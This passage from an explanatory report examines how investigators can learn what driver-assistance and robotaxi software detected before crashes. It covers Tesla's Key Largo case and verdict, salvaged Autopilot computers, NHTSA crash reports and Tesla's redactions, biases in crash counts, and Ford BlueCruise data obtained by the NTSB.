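The Netherlands Forensic Institute, the Dutch government's forensic laboratory, showed that a car's logs can be decoded without the manufacturer's help when it announced in October 2021 that it had reverse-engineered Tesla's. The logs recorded speed, accelerator position, steering angle, brake use and the operation of Autopilot, in some cases going back more than a year. Tesla had given the institute data in earlier investigations, but the institute said the company supplied only the signals an investigator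 asked for, over a limited period. Investigators therefore couldn't get signals they didn't know existed.

Those logs can show whether Autopilot was on and how quickly the driver reacted. Neither fact reveals what the software recognised, which is why the snapshot mattered so much at Key Largo.

### The missing snapshot at Key Largo

On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home on Card Sound Road, an unlit two-lane road, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction at 62 mph and hit a Chevrolet Tahoe parked beyond the end of the road. The Tahoe struck Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo, who were standing next to it. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo was seriously injured.

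Corporal David Riso of the Florida Highway Patrol removed the Autopilot computer and contacted Tesla in May. According to Kushner, a Tesla lawyer asked Riso to put his request in a letter and referred him to a technician at a service centre in Coral Gables. Riso testified that in June the technician, Michael Calafell, connected the computer to another Tesla and told him about half an hour later that the file was corrupted. Tesla gave Riso the infotainment data and one video from the front camera. He closed the case without the snapshot more than a year after the crash.

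Calafell usually handled damaged batteries. He confirmed that he had no training in forensic data recovery and had done nothing to protect the data before switching the computer on. He had earlier sworn in a declaration that he never received the computer or powered it up that day, and later said he had not reviewed the declaration thoroughly. Alan Moore, an engineer who testified for the victims, told Kushner that the computers began overwriting their data as soon as Calafell plugged them in.

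Benavides' estate sued Tesla in April 2021, and Angulo sued the following year. From May 2023 they asked Tesla for the crash data and the augmented video. According to the District Court's sanctions order, Tesla said its search found the front camera's video and some diagnostic logs but no snapshot. Tesla had searched two indexes, one organized by the computer's ID and the other by the trip's ID, and concluded that the car had never sent the package. In May 2024 it told the court that it had already handed over everything it had.

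In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Highway Patrol, and on 30 October both sides inspected them together. The plaintiffs had brought in a specialist known online as greentheonly, or Green, who takes Tesla computers apart as a hobby. Kushner reports that Green worked directly on the chips and extracted the data in about five hours. Jason Lewis, a former Secret Service cybersecurity expert, checked each step and made four identical copies, one for each party.

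Green then searched a copy on his laptop. FlowingData's *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in 243m ruling* (2025) quotes the Washington Post's report that within minutes he found key data marked for deletion and confirmation that Tesla had received it. The mark doesn't show that a person chose to delete the car's copy, since a computer may clear files automatically after sending them. The confirmation was more damaging because it contradicted Tesla's statement that the car had never sent the snapshot.

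Kushner quotes a November 2024 letter in which Tesla's outside lawyer still wrote that the data sent to Tesla included neither the crash video nor the snapshot. If that date is right, he wrote the letter after the joint inspection.

The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding and destroying evidence and asked the court to decide the case against the company, or at least to treat the car as defective. Tesla admitted that it had held the snapshot since the start of the litigation, but said that failing to find it was a reasonable mistake or, at worst, negligence. In April 2025 Judge Beth Bloom ruled that the failure was negligent and ordered Tesla to pay the resulting costs. She was not persuaded that Tesla had wilfully withheld the data or tried to destroy it.

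Law360's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* reports that at the trial in July 2025 a Tesla software engineer could not explain how the data had been deleted or moved. Kushner quotes another employee, David Shoemaker, who testified that someone at Tesla had most plausibly deleted a large batch of files that happened to include the snapshot. In its motion for a new trial, Tesla (2025) called the allegation of a deliberate cover-up false and cited Bloom's ruling.

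The court therefore found negligence. Allegations that data was deleted need particular care. Kushner's article originally included a claim by lawyers in a separate Texas case that Tesla had probably deleted Autopilot data in that case. The claim was withdrawn after the same lawyers said they had found that Tesla had not deleted the data.

### What the car had detected

The recovered data showed that the car had detected the Tahoe. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) treats as undisputed that, while McGee was reaching for his phone, the car detected a stop sign, the line at the junction, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the parked Tahoe. The car gave no audible warning of any of them and did not apply the emergency brakes.

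The software had put the SUV on its list of objects, so "unfamiliar object" would have been the wrong diagnosis, and training the detector on more pictures of parked SUVs would have been the wrong repair. Someone with only the front camera's video could easily have blamed an unfamiliar scene, because the road was dark and didn't continue straight ahead, and the SUV stood where cars don't normally drive.

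The two sides disagreed about why the car failed to brake. McGee had set the cruise control, which limited the car to 45 mph on that road, and then pressed the accelerator to go faster. About 66 seconds before the crash, the dashboard showed a message that the cruise control would not brake. Autopilot kept steering because he never pressed the pedal by more than 20%. The plaintiffs disputed Tesla's argument that pressing the accelerator had also disabled the automatic emergency braking.

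Tesla's second explanation, in its motion, is that it designed the emergency braking only for objects in the car's lane, and that no car sold in 2019 would have braked for a vehicle parked off the road. Kushner reports that a Tesla representative testified that the system would not act in a T-junction collision. Even Moore, the plaintiffs' expert, did not firmly conclude that the emergency braking should have acted.

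In both of its explanations, Tesla accepts that the car detected the Tahoe. One is that the driver overrode the system by pressing the accelerator, and the other is that the system's design was limited. The override can't fully explain the lack of a warning, though, because a car can sound an alarm while the driver is pressing a pedal. A design that ignored everything outside the lane might explain why the car neither warned the driver nor braked.

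The timing of the detection also matters. The plaintiffs said the logs would prove that the car's radar had detected the Tahoe from more than 350 feet (107 metres) away. At 62 mph, a car covers that distance in just under four seconds and can stop in about 55 metres if it brakes at 7 m/s², so it could have waited a full second after the detection and still stopped with more than 20 metres to spare. But the 350 feet is the plaintiffs' claim, not a finding by the court. If the software had registered the Tahoe only in the last second, late recognition might still have contributed to the crash.

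Autopilot switched off with a visual alert about 1.65 seconds before impact, when the car was about 46 metres from the Tahoe. Even with full braking from that moment, the car would have hit the Tahoe at about 25 mph, or at about 51 mph if the driver had taken one second to react.

The record doesn't rule out every kind of unfamiliarity. According to Kushner, the line showing the car's planned path in the augmented video jumped about as the road ended, and at one point led straight into the SUV. The path-planning software may have had little training on roads that end this way. Testing this would require driving toward an empty T-junction repeatedly to see whether the planned path jumps there too.

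When Tesla gave radar a bigger role in September 2016, Elon Musk said the car would brake even for a dense object it could not recognise, such as an alien spaceship, according to the summary judgment order. Something like the opposite happened at Key Largo, where the car identified an ordinary object and kept going.

Crashes that look alike from the roadside can involve different failures. Eight weeks before the Key Largo crash, on 1 March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 on Autopilot drove under a tractor-trailer crossing a highway in Delray Beach, also in Florida, killing the driver, Jeremy Banner. Kushner reports that the NTSB found the car's vision system had not detected the trailer. Both Teslas drove into a large vehicle without braking, but only the Delray Beach crash involved a failure of detection, which an unfamiliar view of a trailer might explain.

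### The verdict and the appeal

On 1 August 2025 a jury found that Tesla had sold the car with a defect that was a legal cause of the harm. It assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla and 67% to McGee, who had already settled with the victims. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists $19.5 million for Benavides' estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. The first two figures are Tesla's 33% share of the damages. The jury put Angulo's total damages at $70 million, for example.

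According to Tesla's motion, the plaintiffs' design arguments were that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not meant for, did too little to keep them attentive, and limited emergency braking to objects in the lane. They also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate. A jury could accept any of these arguments and still believe that the detector worked perfectly, so the verdict is not a finding that the perception system failed.

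Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, arguing that McGee's recklessness alone had caused the crash and that the evidence about missing data had inflamed the jury. Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying the trial evidence "more than supported" it.

Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and three other business groups supported Tesla in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*. The plaintiffs defended the verdict in September, arguing that McGee had been misled about Autopilot's safety and that the car's defects led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November, Tesla was still urging the court to throw out the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The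 appeal may change who pays, but it won't change the list of objects the car detected.

### Salvaged computers and the overturned trailer at Fontana

Outsiders can sometimes get a driving computer without a lawsuit by buying one from a wrecked car. The Wall Street Journal bought computers from salvaged Teslas for an investigation published in 2024, according to Notebookcheck's *Hacked Tesla FSD computers disclose alarming raw data on deadly Autopilot accidents*. The newspaper had hackers extract the raw Autopilot data and matched it with footage from the cars' cameras. Separately, it reconstructed 222 crashes by matching state accident reports with the federal crash database, where companies had redacted many details.

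The Tesla veered suddenly in 44 of the 222 crashes (20%). In 31 (14%), it failed to stop or yield, and these crashes tended to be the most severe. The categories describe the car's behavior but don't identify its cause. The Key Largo crash would fit the second category even though the car had detected the obstacle, so the 31 crashes were not necessarily all recognition failures.

One of the Journal's cases is much closer to an OOD failure. Notebookcheck describes a fatal crash in which Autopilot failed to recognise an overturned double trailer blocking a highway, and the car hit it at full speed. The description fits the crash in Fontana, California, on 5 May 2021, when a Tesla Model 3 struck an overturned truck on a freeway before dawn, killing the Tesla's driver. Experts who viewed the Journal's footage said it would take time to train such a system on everything that happens on the roads.

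The Fontana crash is therefore comparable to the Taiwan crash, but it comes with data from inside the car. If the record shows no object where the trailer lay, the failure happened at or before recognition. Driver override and a limit on braking can then explain at most part of the crash, because the software had not identified an object to brake for.

Notebookcheck wrote that the system "didn't know what this was", which leaves some doubt about what the record contained. The software might have listed nothing, or it might have listed an object without a useful label, as Uber's did at Tempe. If it listed an object, the investigator would also have to explain why the car ignored it.

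Darkness or a badly aligned camera could also have caused the miss at Fontana, and either could leave the same gap in the list of objects. Notebookcheck lists insufficient camera calibration among the problems that the Journal found in the crashes it examined. If the record shows that the car was detecting ordinary trucks at similar distances on the same dark road a few seconds earlier, darkness and poor calibration become less likely explanations.

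Even then, the record would not include Tesla's training data, so investigators could conclude only that the software failed to recognise the trailer, probably because of the trailer's unusual position.

Salvaged computers also can't show how often such failures happen. Suppose 1,000 Teslas approach overturned trucks and 990 stop. Only the ten that crash can end up in a salvage yard, so every computer a journalist buys will contain a failure. The sample also leaves out many crashes, because fire destroys some computers, owners repair lightly damaged cars, and the manufacturer or the police may keep the computers from the most serious cases. The set of 222 crashes has a different bias, because the Journal could include only those for which it matched a state report with the federal entry.

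These biases don't weaken the evidence about a single crash. Knowing that 990 other cars stopped would not change what the Fontana car recorded.

### Gaps, custody and consent

A recovered record may be incomplete, and a gap can look like a missed detection. If new data has overwritten the part of the log that listed the truck, the record will look the same as if the software had never detected it. Before concluding that the car missed something, the investigator should check that the timestamps run without a break and that the same frames list other things, such as lane lines and passing cars. At Key Largo the plaintiffs' experts were fortunate to recover the entire snapshot despite the session at the service centre, and other investigators should not count on doing the same.

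The investigator also has to document the chain of custody, meaning who held the computer, when, and what they did to it. The Autopilot computer from Key Largo spent about five years in police storage, so its history is fairly good apart from the June 2019 session and Calafell's conflicting statements about it. A computer from a salvage yard often has no such history. The seller may have switched it on to test it, or may be wrong about which car it came from. Its stored identification number should match the crashed car's, and the time and location of its last trip should match the crash.

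Inspecting the computer with the manufacturer present, as the parties did at Key Largo, makes it harder for either side to claim later that the other altered the data. Tesla still called the recovery methods "unconventional and untested", but it had a copy it could use to check the results. An outsider who decodes a computer alone should give the copy and the decoding software to a second specialist, because a decoding mistake could give an object the wrong label or the wrong time.

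The law on extracting a car's data varies by country and by type of record. In the US, data in the event data recorder belongs to the car's owner or lessee, and others generally need that person's consent or a court order to read it. Copyright law restricts breaking the digital locks on a car's software, with exemptions for repair and good-faith security research. A salvaged computer may still hold the previous owner's contacts and journeys, so owning the computer doesn't resolve every legal question. An investigator should take legal advice before extracting anything and should copy only the data needed to investigate the crash.

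The simplest way to get the car's data is with the owner's written consent. An investigator should get it quickly, because after a serious crash the insurer often takes over the wreck and sells it within weeks. The investigator should also immediately ask the owner and the insurer to keep the car, leave its computers switched off and refuse any offer to download the data until a forensic specialist has made a copy.

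## Reading the crash reports that companies file

An investigator who can't get the car's computer may still find the crash in a federal database. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report certain US crashes involving driver assistance or automated driving, and NHTSA publishes the reports every month. The companies write the reports themselves, and Tesla blacks out the part most useful for diagnosis in nearly all of its reports about customers' cars.

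### What a company has to report

The current order, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028. It binds only the companies NHTSA has served with it, of which there were 106 in May 2026, including carmakers, robotaxi operators and suppliers such as Mobileye. A crash falls under the order if it happened on a public road in the US and the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. The reporting deadline depends on the type of system and the harm done.

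| Result of the crash | Level 2 (driver assistance) | Levels 3 to 5 (automated driving) |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away, but none of the above | No report | 5 days |
| Only property damage, above $1,000 | No report | 15th of the next month |
| Less damage, if the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report | 15th of the next month |

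Before the 2025 amendment, companies had to report any Level 2 crash in which a vehicle was towed away, and some press articles still describe the order that way. Consumer Reports objected in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* that the new version dropped some reporting and did little about companies that under-report.

This gap matters for OOD failures because minor collisions with odd objects could reveal a weakness before it kills someone, and the database leaves them out for the most numerous cars. If a customer's Tesla on Autopilot hits a sofa and needs a tow truck, but no airbag deploys and nobody goes to hospital, Tesla doesn't have to report it. When a robotaxi scrapes a chain at walking pace, its operator does file a report.

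The deadline runs from the day the company has "notice" of the crash, a term the order defines broadly. A news article, a lawsuit or a customer's complaint counts, even if the company hasn't verified it. Under that definition, an investigator's letter alleging a reportable crash should count too. A company that fails to report fully and on time risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

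Companies may claim that three fields are confidential business information: the version of the automation, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the narrative, a free-text account of the crash. A company ticks a box to withhold either of the first two, but in the narrative it must bracket the specific words it wants to hide. The public file then omits the information claimed as confidential, although NHTSA can later reject the claim.

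The form has no field for what the perception system detected, so that information appears only if the company chooses to include it in the narrative.

The order has not changed since. In a May notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA kept the requirements as they were and said it planned to make them a permanent regulation. The Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026), a November roundup of the agency's rulemaking, doesn't mention a proposal to do so.

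### One narrative, phrase by phrase

In May 2026 a Tesla robotaxi in Houston hit a tree stump at 2 mph. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* quotes most of the narrative Tesla filed. "ADS" is the order's abbreviation for an automated driving system.

| Tesla's words | What an investigator learns | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| "was stopped on a dead end residential road" | The car needed help before anything went wrong | Whether it had detected an obstacle, run out of route or failed to interpret the scene |
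| "While the ADS was being supported remotely" | A person elsewhere was involved | Whether that person steered or only suggested a path |
| "the vehicle entered a grassy slope" | The car left the road | Whether the software had classed the grass as free space |
| "the remote assistance operator continued to recover the vehicle" | The person was still involved at the moment of impact | Which camera views they had, and with how much delay |
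| "made contact with a hidden tree stump" | What the car hit | Whether the software had the stump on its list of objects, and whether automatic braking was active |

In a separate field, Tesla entered the driver as "Remote (Commercial / Test)", which suggests that a remote operator was steering. The leading explanation is therefore a mistake by that operator, but the perception system may also have failed. If the software had detected the stump, it could have braked or warned the operator.

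Tesla's description of the stump as "hidden" is a judgement. If grass covered the stump completely, no camera could have captured it. If the stump was visible from the car but not on the operator's screen, the remote link was at fault. An outsider could help determine which happened by photographing the stump from the height of the car's cameras, as long as nobody has cut the grass since.

Another report from the same batch is more relevant to perception. In Dallas in May, a Tesla robotaxi turned into a car park at 5 mph and drove into "a thin metal chain that was blocking the entrance". Another did much the same in Austin in September 2025, at 6 mph. Two such crashes in a small fleet suggest a weakness with chains across entrances. The reports don't show whether unfamiliarity was the cause. A thin chain covers few pixels, so a detector could miss it even if its training data included many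 chains. The planner may also have treated the entrance as open.

To separate these causes, an investigator could drive a car with the same software towards a chain, a rope and a solid bar of the same thickness. If the car stopped for the bar but not the chain, thickness alone could not explain the failure.

A report's narrative can also conflict with its other fields. In a June report from Austin, Tesla wrote that its car "came to a stop" before an SUV reversed into it, but entered the car's movement before the crash as "Backing". An investigator should compare the narrative with the other fields before relying on either.

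### The 17 robotaxi narratives

Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin in June 2025. For most of the following year, it withheld the whole narrative in every robotaxi crash report it filed. According to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*, Tesla was the only operator of automated cars to do so, while Waymo, Zoox, Avride and May Mobility published detailed accounts. Tesla argued that it would "suffer financial harm" if competitors could use the information to judge its progress.

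In May 2026 Tesla refiled the old reports with the narratives visible. They cover 17 crashes between July 2025 and March 2026, all in Austin and all with a safety monitor in the car. Electrek summarises each crash, and the summaries fall into the following groups.

| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another road user ran into the Tesla | 8 |
| The automated system touched a fixed object or a parked vehicle | 6 |
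| A remote operator drove into something | 2 |
| A dog ran into the car | 1 |

The crashes were mostly trivial. Only two caused injuries, both minor. One led to hospital treatment, after an SUV hit the Tesla from behind as it crept forward at 2 mph. The highest speed was 27 mph, in the crash with the dog, which ran off afterwards.

So the redactions had not hidden the serious failure of the automated system that some critics had suspected. But Electrek's later statement that most of the crashes were rear-endings and sideswipes by inattentive drivers is a slight overstatement, since other road users ran into the Tesla in only eight of the 17. Tesla also wrote all the narratives, and the safety monitors may have prevented worse crashes.

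The redactions hid the fact that remote operators were driving in two of the crashes. In July 2025 an operator drove a stuck car over a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph, and in January 2026 another drove into a construction barricade at 9 mph. According to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, remote workers at other companies typically advise the software and don't drive the car. Without the narratives, an investigator could easily have blamed the perception system for missing the fence.

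Every remote intervention in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, as Electrek observes, because the reports only cover collisions. The number of remote interventions that went well is not public, so nobody outside Tesla can say how risky these interventions are.

The six cases in which the automated system hit something only modestly support an OOD explanation. The car hit the chain, a trailer hitch sticking out into the street, a wooden pole, a parked tow truck and two kerbs, one of them after a puncture. The chain and the hitch could plausibly have been unfamiliar objects. Poles, kerbs and parked trucks are ordinary, and the car was reversing when it hit the pole and one of the kerbs. Electrek suspects that radar or ultrasonic sensors could have helped, in which case some of these crashes would be sensor problems.

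Tesla's claim of financial harm is hard to test because nobody has published evidence of such harm. The narratives give an object, a manoeuvre and a speed, but don't describe how the software works. A rival could learn from them that the cars clip objects at low speed and that remote staff sometimes drive them, but Tesla's competitors had been publishing the same kind of detail about their own cars.

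### Customers' cars are still redacted

The May release covered only the robotaxis. According to Artvoice's *Tesla Autopilot Hits A Record 207 Crashes In A Single Month*, Tesla has redacted the narrative in 99.9% of its 3,763 driver-assistance reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact essentially none. The driver-assistance reports include most of the fatal crashes. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) still relied on redacted federal records.

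Outsiders can sometimes work out which crash a redacted report describes. Lambert (2026) keeps a list of such matches for Electrek in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*. ClubAlfa's *Guida autonoma, Tesla segnala gli incidenti mortali e poi censura quasi tutto* explains the method. The public file still gives the city, month, vehicle, type of road, speed before the crash and time of day in UTC. The investigator converts the time to local time and looks for a police record that fits. For example, a crash at 9:25 p.m. in Florida in early October would appear as 1:25 a.m. A match is fairly reliable in a small town with one fatal Tesla crash that month, but less so in a large city.

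Electrek's *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was active in strange fatal crash* matched one of Tesla's reports to a crash in Clute, Texas, on 20 May 2026. A Model 3 left the road, broke through a park fence, hit the buildings of a disused swimming pool and caught fire, killing its 23-year-old driver. The police initially thought he had had a medical emergency. Tesla's report gives a speed of 104 mph and marks the system as "Verified Engaged". Tesla withheld the narrative, the software version and the field on the operational design domain, so readers can't tell from the report whether the driver was using Autopilot or Full Self-Driving.

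The label doesn't establish that the system was steering when the car left the road, though Electrek may be right to take it to mean that the system was on. Under the order, a system counts as engaged if it was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, or if the driver tried to switch it on and it didn't turn on. At 104 mph, a car covers about 1.4 kilometres in 30 seconds.

The reported speed, 104 mph, is more informative. Electrek points out that neither system would normally drive that fast on a residential street, so the driver probably had his foot on the accelerator, perhaps involuntarily. That figure could also be wrong. None of this suggests that the car met an unfamiliar scene, though the public file can't rule that out.

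Two other matches involve Teslas that stopped on freeways at night in October 2025, one in Florida and one in Arizona. Other vehicles hit them, and both Tesla drivers died. TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes* mentions that the software may have braked for an obstacle that wasn't there, or the car may have stopped because the driver fell ill or asleep. Braking for a nonexistent obstacle could be an OOD failure, since the model may mistake an unfamiliar shadow or sign for an object. Stopping because the driver was unresponsive would be what the system's designers intended. Tesla's report on the Florida crash gives the car's speed as 0 mph and its movement as "Stopped", which fits both explanations.

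Even a redacted report can help an investigator identify records to request. The Clute report, for example, shows that Tesla had telematics data, which the car sent over the mobile network.

Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on SGO Extension* (2026) accepts that some technical details may be trade secrets but objects to companies redacting what happened in a crash. NHTSA replied in its May notice that federal law limits what it can release and that it would keep reviewing the companies' claims.

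### Why the counts mislead

Tesla accounts for 85% of all driver-assistance crash reports, according to Artvoice, but this doesn't show that its system is more dangerous than others. Tesla has many cars with such a system, its customers may use it more, and the company learns of many crashes through data sent by the cars.

A company can report only the crashes it knows about. One company's cars might send it data after nearly every crash, while another company might learn of crashes mostly through complaints and lawsuits.

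| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven with the system on | 1,000 million | 200 million |
| Reportable crashes | 100 | 40 |
| Share the company learns of | 95% | 25% |
| Reports filed | 95 | 10 |
| Reports per 100 million miles | 9.5 | 5 |
| Actual crashes per 100 million miles | 10 | 20 |

Company A files more than nine times as many reports, though its system crashes half as often per mile. Dividing the reports by mileage helps but still ranks the companies incorrectly. A fair comparison needs both the mileage and the share of crashes each company learns of, but NHTSA's Standing General Order doesn't require companies to report either. NHTSA's *SGO 2021-01 Data Element Definitions* warns users that access to crash data may affect reporting.

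The same problem affects comparisons over time. If better modems let Company B learn of 75% of its crashes, its reports would triple without any change in safety.

Even a well-connected car can fail to report its own crash if the impact or a fire destroys its modem. The company may therefore miss some of the most severe crashes unless it hears of them from the police or the press. Gaps in a company's data can also hide a whole type of crash, as NHTSA suspects happened with Full Self-Driving crashes in poor visibility.

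Late reports distort the monthly totals. By October 2025, NHTSA had opened an audit query, AQ25002, into Tesla's reporting. That month it sent Tesla a letter, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), which lists more than 100 reports that Tesla may have filed late and states that many crashes happened several months or more before Tesla reported them. Preliminary information pointed to faulty communication modules in some cars. Tesla had also found that some of its data sources were not picking up crashes as intended, and had begun searching the older data.

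A late report doesn't necessarily break the rules, because the five days start when the company learns of the crash. NHTSA therefore asked when Tesla first received notice of each crash. It also asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people, which The Independent had covered in September 2025. A newspaper article alone could have counted as notice of that crash. TechRadar described the investigation as still open in September 2026.

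The absence of a report is weak evidence that the system was off, especially in the first months after a crash. Counting reports by filing date can also make a backlog look like a sudden rise in crashes.

The reports include duplicates because a company that learns something new has to file a complete new version of its report, and two companies may both report the same crash if they have different information. NHTSA expects 3,704 first reports of Level 2 crashes a year and 333 updates, so counting every row would overstate the number of crashes by about 9%. NHTSA also warns that some companies used to label Level 2 systems as automated driving, and vice versa.

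With small fleets, chance alone can produce large differences in crash rates between cities. Electrek contrasts Austin, where about 16 active Tesla robotaxis had two of the four crashes in one batch of reports, with Houston, where three cars had one. If all 26 cars in Austin, Dallas and Houston were equally likely to crash, the chance of at least one of the four crashes happening in Houston would be 1 − (23/26)⁴, or 39%, so one crash there is no reason to think that Houston is harder for the cars.

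### The senators' letter

On 16 June 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to close several of these gaps. Their letter (Office of Senator Markey, 2026) followed a Reuters investigation into Tesla's claims that Full Self-Driving is far safer than human drivers. They object that Tesla counts a crash against the system only if it was on within five seconds of impact, whereas the order uses 30 seconds. If a driver took over from a failing system ten seconds before a crash, the crash would appear in NHTSA's data but not in Tesla's statistics.

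However, the longer window also includes crashes in which the system was working properly, but the driver switched it off and then made an unrelated mistake. The reports would be more useful for diagnosis if companies gave the exact time the system disengaged.

The senators want companies to disclose mileage, fleet size, road type and operating conditions, and to report some incidents that don't involve a crash, such as blocking an ambulance or passing a stopped school bus. They also asked why NHTSA lets Tesla redact "all details" of its crashes. This overstates the redaction, because speed, location and whether the driving system was engaged stay public, and Tesla had released its robotaxi narratives the month before. The claim is nearly true of the narratives about customers' cars.

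They requested written answers by 6 July. NHTSA had already turned down similar proposals in its May notice. It called the order "an early-warning mechanism" that was not designed for comparing companies. The agency said it could ask for mileage and other details when it investigates a particular problem.

Mileage would help readers compare companies but not explain the crash in Clute. The most useful change for explaining it would be to publish the narrative, the software version, and a new field for what the car had detected in its path.

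## Who can compel the data

Carmakers probably won't publish what a crashed car had detected unless a new rule requires it, because they have commercial reasons to keep the data private and the law often lets them. Crash investigators, regulators and judges can already demand much of it, but the public sees only part of what they obtain.

### The companies' case for secrecy

Carmakers' main argument is that the data are trade secrets. Under US law, information can be a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable steps to protect it and it is valuable because competitors don't have it. A company that has spent years collecting rare road scenes has an interest in keeping them from rivals. Companies also argue that footage would expose the people in it, that technical details would help attackers, and that the public would use raw crash counts to make unfair comparisons.

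These data keep much of their protection after a company hands them to a federal agency. The Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information from disclosure. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a company claiming this exemption no longer has to show that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm, at least if it normally keeps the information private and the government has assured it of privacy. The Trade Secrets Act also makes it a crime for federal employees to release trade secrets without legal authority. However, vehicle safety law requires NHTSA to disclose information about a defect if the agency decides that disclosure will help carry out a recall.

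How strong each argument is depends on the kind of data.

| | Trade secrets | Privacy | Security | Unfair comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash narrative | Weak | Weak, if it leaves out names | Weak | Moderate |
| Software version | Weak | None | Weak | Moderate |
| Raw video | Weak | Strong | Weak | Weak |
| Model weights | Strong | Weak | Strong | None |

A crash narrative mostly describes events on a public road that a bystander could have seen. The software version is hardly secret either, since owners can usually read it on the car's screen, and Waymo gave the dates of its software releases in the school-bus recall report that NHTSA published.

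Raw video shows the road rather than the software, so trade secrecy is a weak argument for withholding it unless the software's annotations appear on the video. Privacy is a stronger argument, because the footage may show faces, number plates or someone dying. But a company can blur faces, and it can't easily cite the privacy of a driver or bereaved family who are asking for the footage.

Model weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine what a neural network computes. A rival with the weights would have a working copy of the product. An attacker could test thousands of altered road signs on that copy in private. Most of the attacks that Wang and colleagues developed using public detectors failed on production cars, and an attacker with the real weights could probably do better.

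An investigator rarely needs the model's weights, though. The company could run the crash video and a video of an upright truck through the exact software version the car was using, while an independent expert watched, and hand over only the detector's scores. This would test the out-of-distribution (OOD) explanation more directly than any stand-in model can.

Crash counts without mileage are misleading, so the worry about unfair comparisons is reasonable. But the companies have the mileage and publish comparisons when it suits them. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) repeats a figure from Waymo's own data, covering 170 million miles, that its cars are 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians.

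Companies also release crash data selectively. Tesla did so after the crash in Katy, Texas, and its claim that the driver had fully pressed the accelerator was correct, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. But a company that can choose when to publish will tend to do so when the data clear it, so the public gets a biased sample even if every disclosure is accurate.

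### What full access showed about BlueCruise

The NTSB can subpoena evidence, but it usually gets a manufacturer's data by making the company a party to the investigation. A party supplies engineers and documents, helps establish the facts and can propose findings. It can't send lawyers, needs permission to release evidence, and takes no part in deciding the board's conclusions. In April 2018 the board removed Tesla as a party to its investigation of a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, because Tesla had released information about the crash. Tesla said it had withdrawn.

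Litigants can't use the board's reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, which gives companies a reason to be open with it.

In the two BlueCruise investigations, the NTSB depended heavily on Ford's help. Police could read the airbag module, which holds speed and pedal data, but only Ford could retrieve and decrypt the records from the driver-facing camera and BlueCruise. In the Philadelphia crash, the BlueCruise module stored what the combined camera and radar system identified as the vehicle ahead.

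| Seconds before impact | Vehicle ahead, according to the record | What was probably there |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 and 1.8 | Moving, 71 m ahead and about 5 m to the right | A Hyundai Genesis that had just swerved round the stopped cars |
| 1.6 to 0.6 | None | The stopped Hyundai Elantra that the Ford hit |
| 0.4 | Stationary, 15 m ahead | The Elantra |
| 0.2 | Stationary, 8 m ahead | The Elantra |

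The car was doing about 71 mph, so Ford's rule against slowing for stationary vehicles when travelling above 65 mph applied. Emergency braking had no such cut-off, but it required a detection confidence of 5 on a scale from 0 to 5, and the recorded confidence was 0 throughout. The record also rules out two other causes, because the driver had not switched emergency braking off and the camera reported no blockage. The car requested a collision warning only in the last 0.2 seconds.

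An outsider could not have learned of the 65 mph rule from the owner's manual, which warns that cruise control is not a collision avoidance system but does not mention the rule. The absence of such a limit from a manual is therefore weak evidence that the limit doesn't exist.

The record does not show, however, whether the software detected the Elantra. A small image from the forward camera, 160 by 120 pixels, shows the car about 30 metres ahead one second before impact, with what looks like a person beside it. The record lists no vehicle at that moment. The system tracks many objects, but the module stores only the one classified as the vehicle ahead in the same lane. So the software may have missed the Elantra, or detected it without selecting it as the vehicle to follow. Unfamiliarity would be a plausible cause of a missed detection, although the back of a saloon car is a very common sight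 on the road. It would be a less plausible explanation if the software had detected the car but not selected it.

The record also starts too late, only two seconds before impact. The Ford was then about 64 metres from the Elantra, too close to stop in time under firm braking, which would have taken about 72 metres at 7 m/s². The road layout gave a clear view of at least 160 metres, or about five seconds at the Ford's speed, but the module kept nothing from the first three of those seconds. The board therefore could not tell when the Genesis had changed lanes or how long it had hidden the Elantra.

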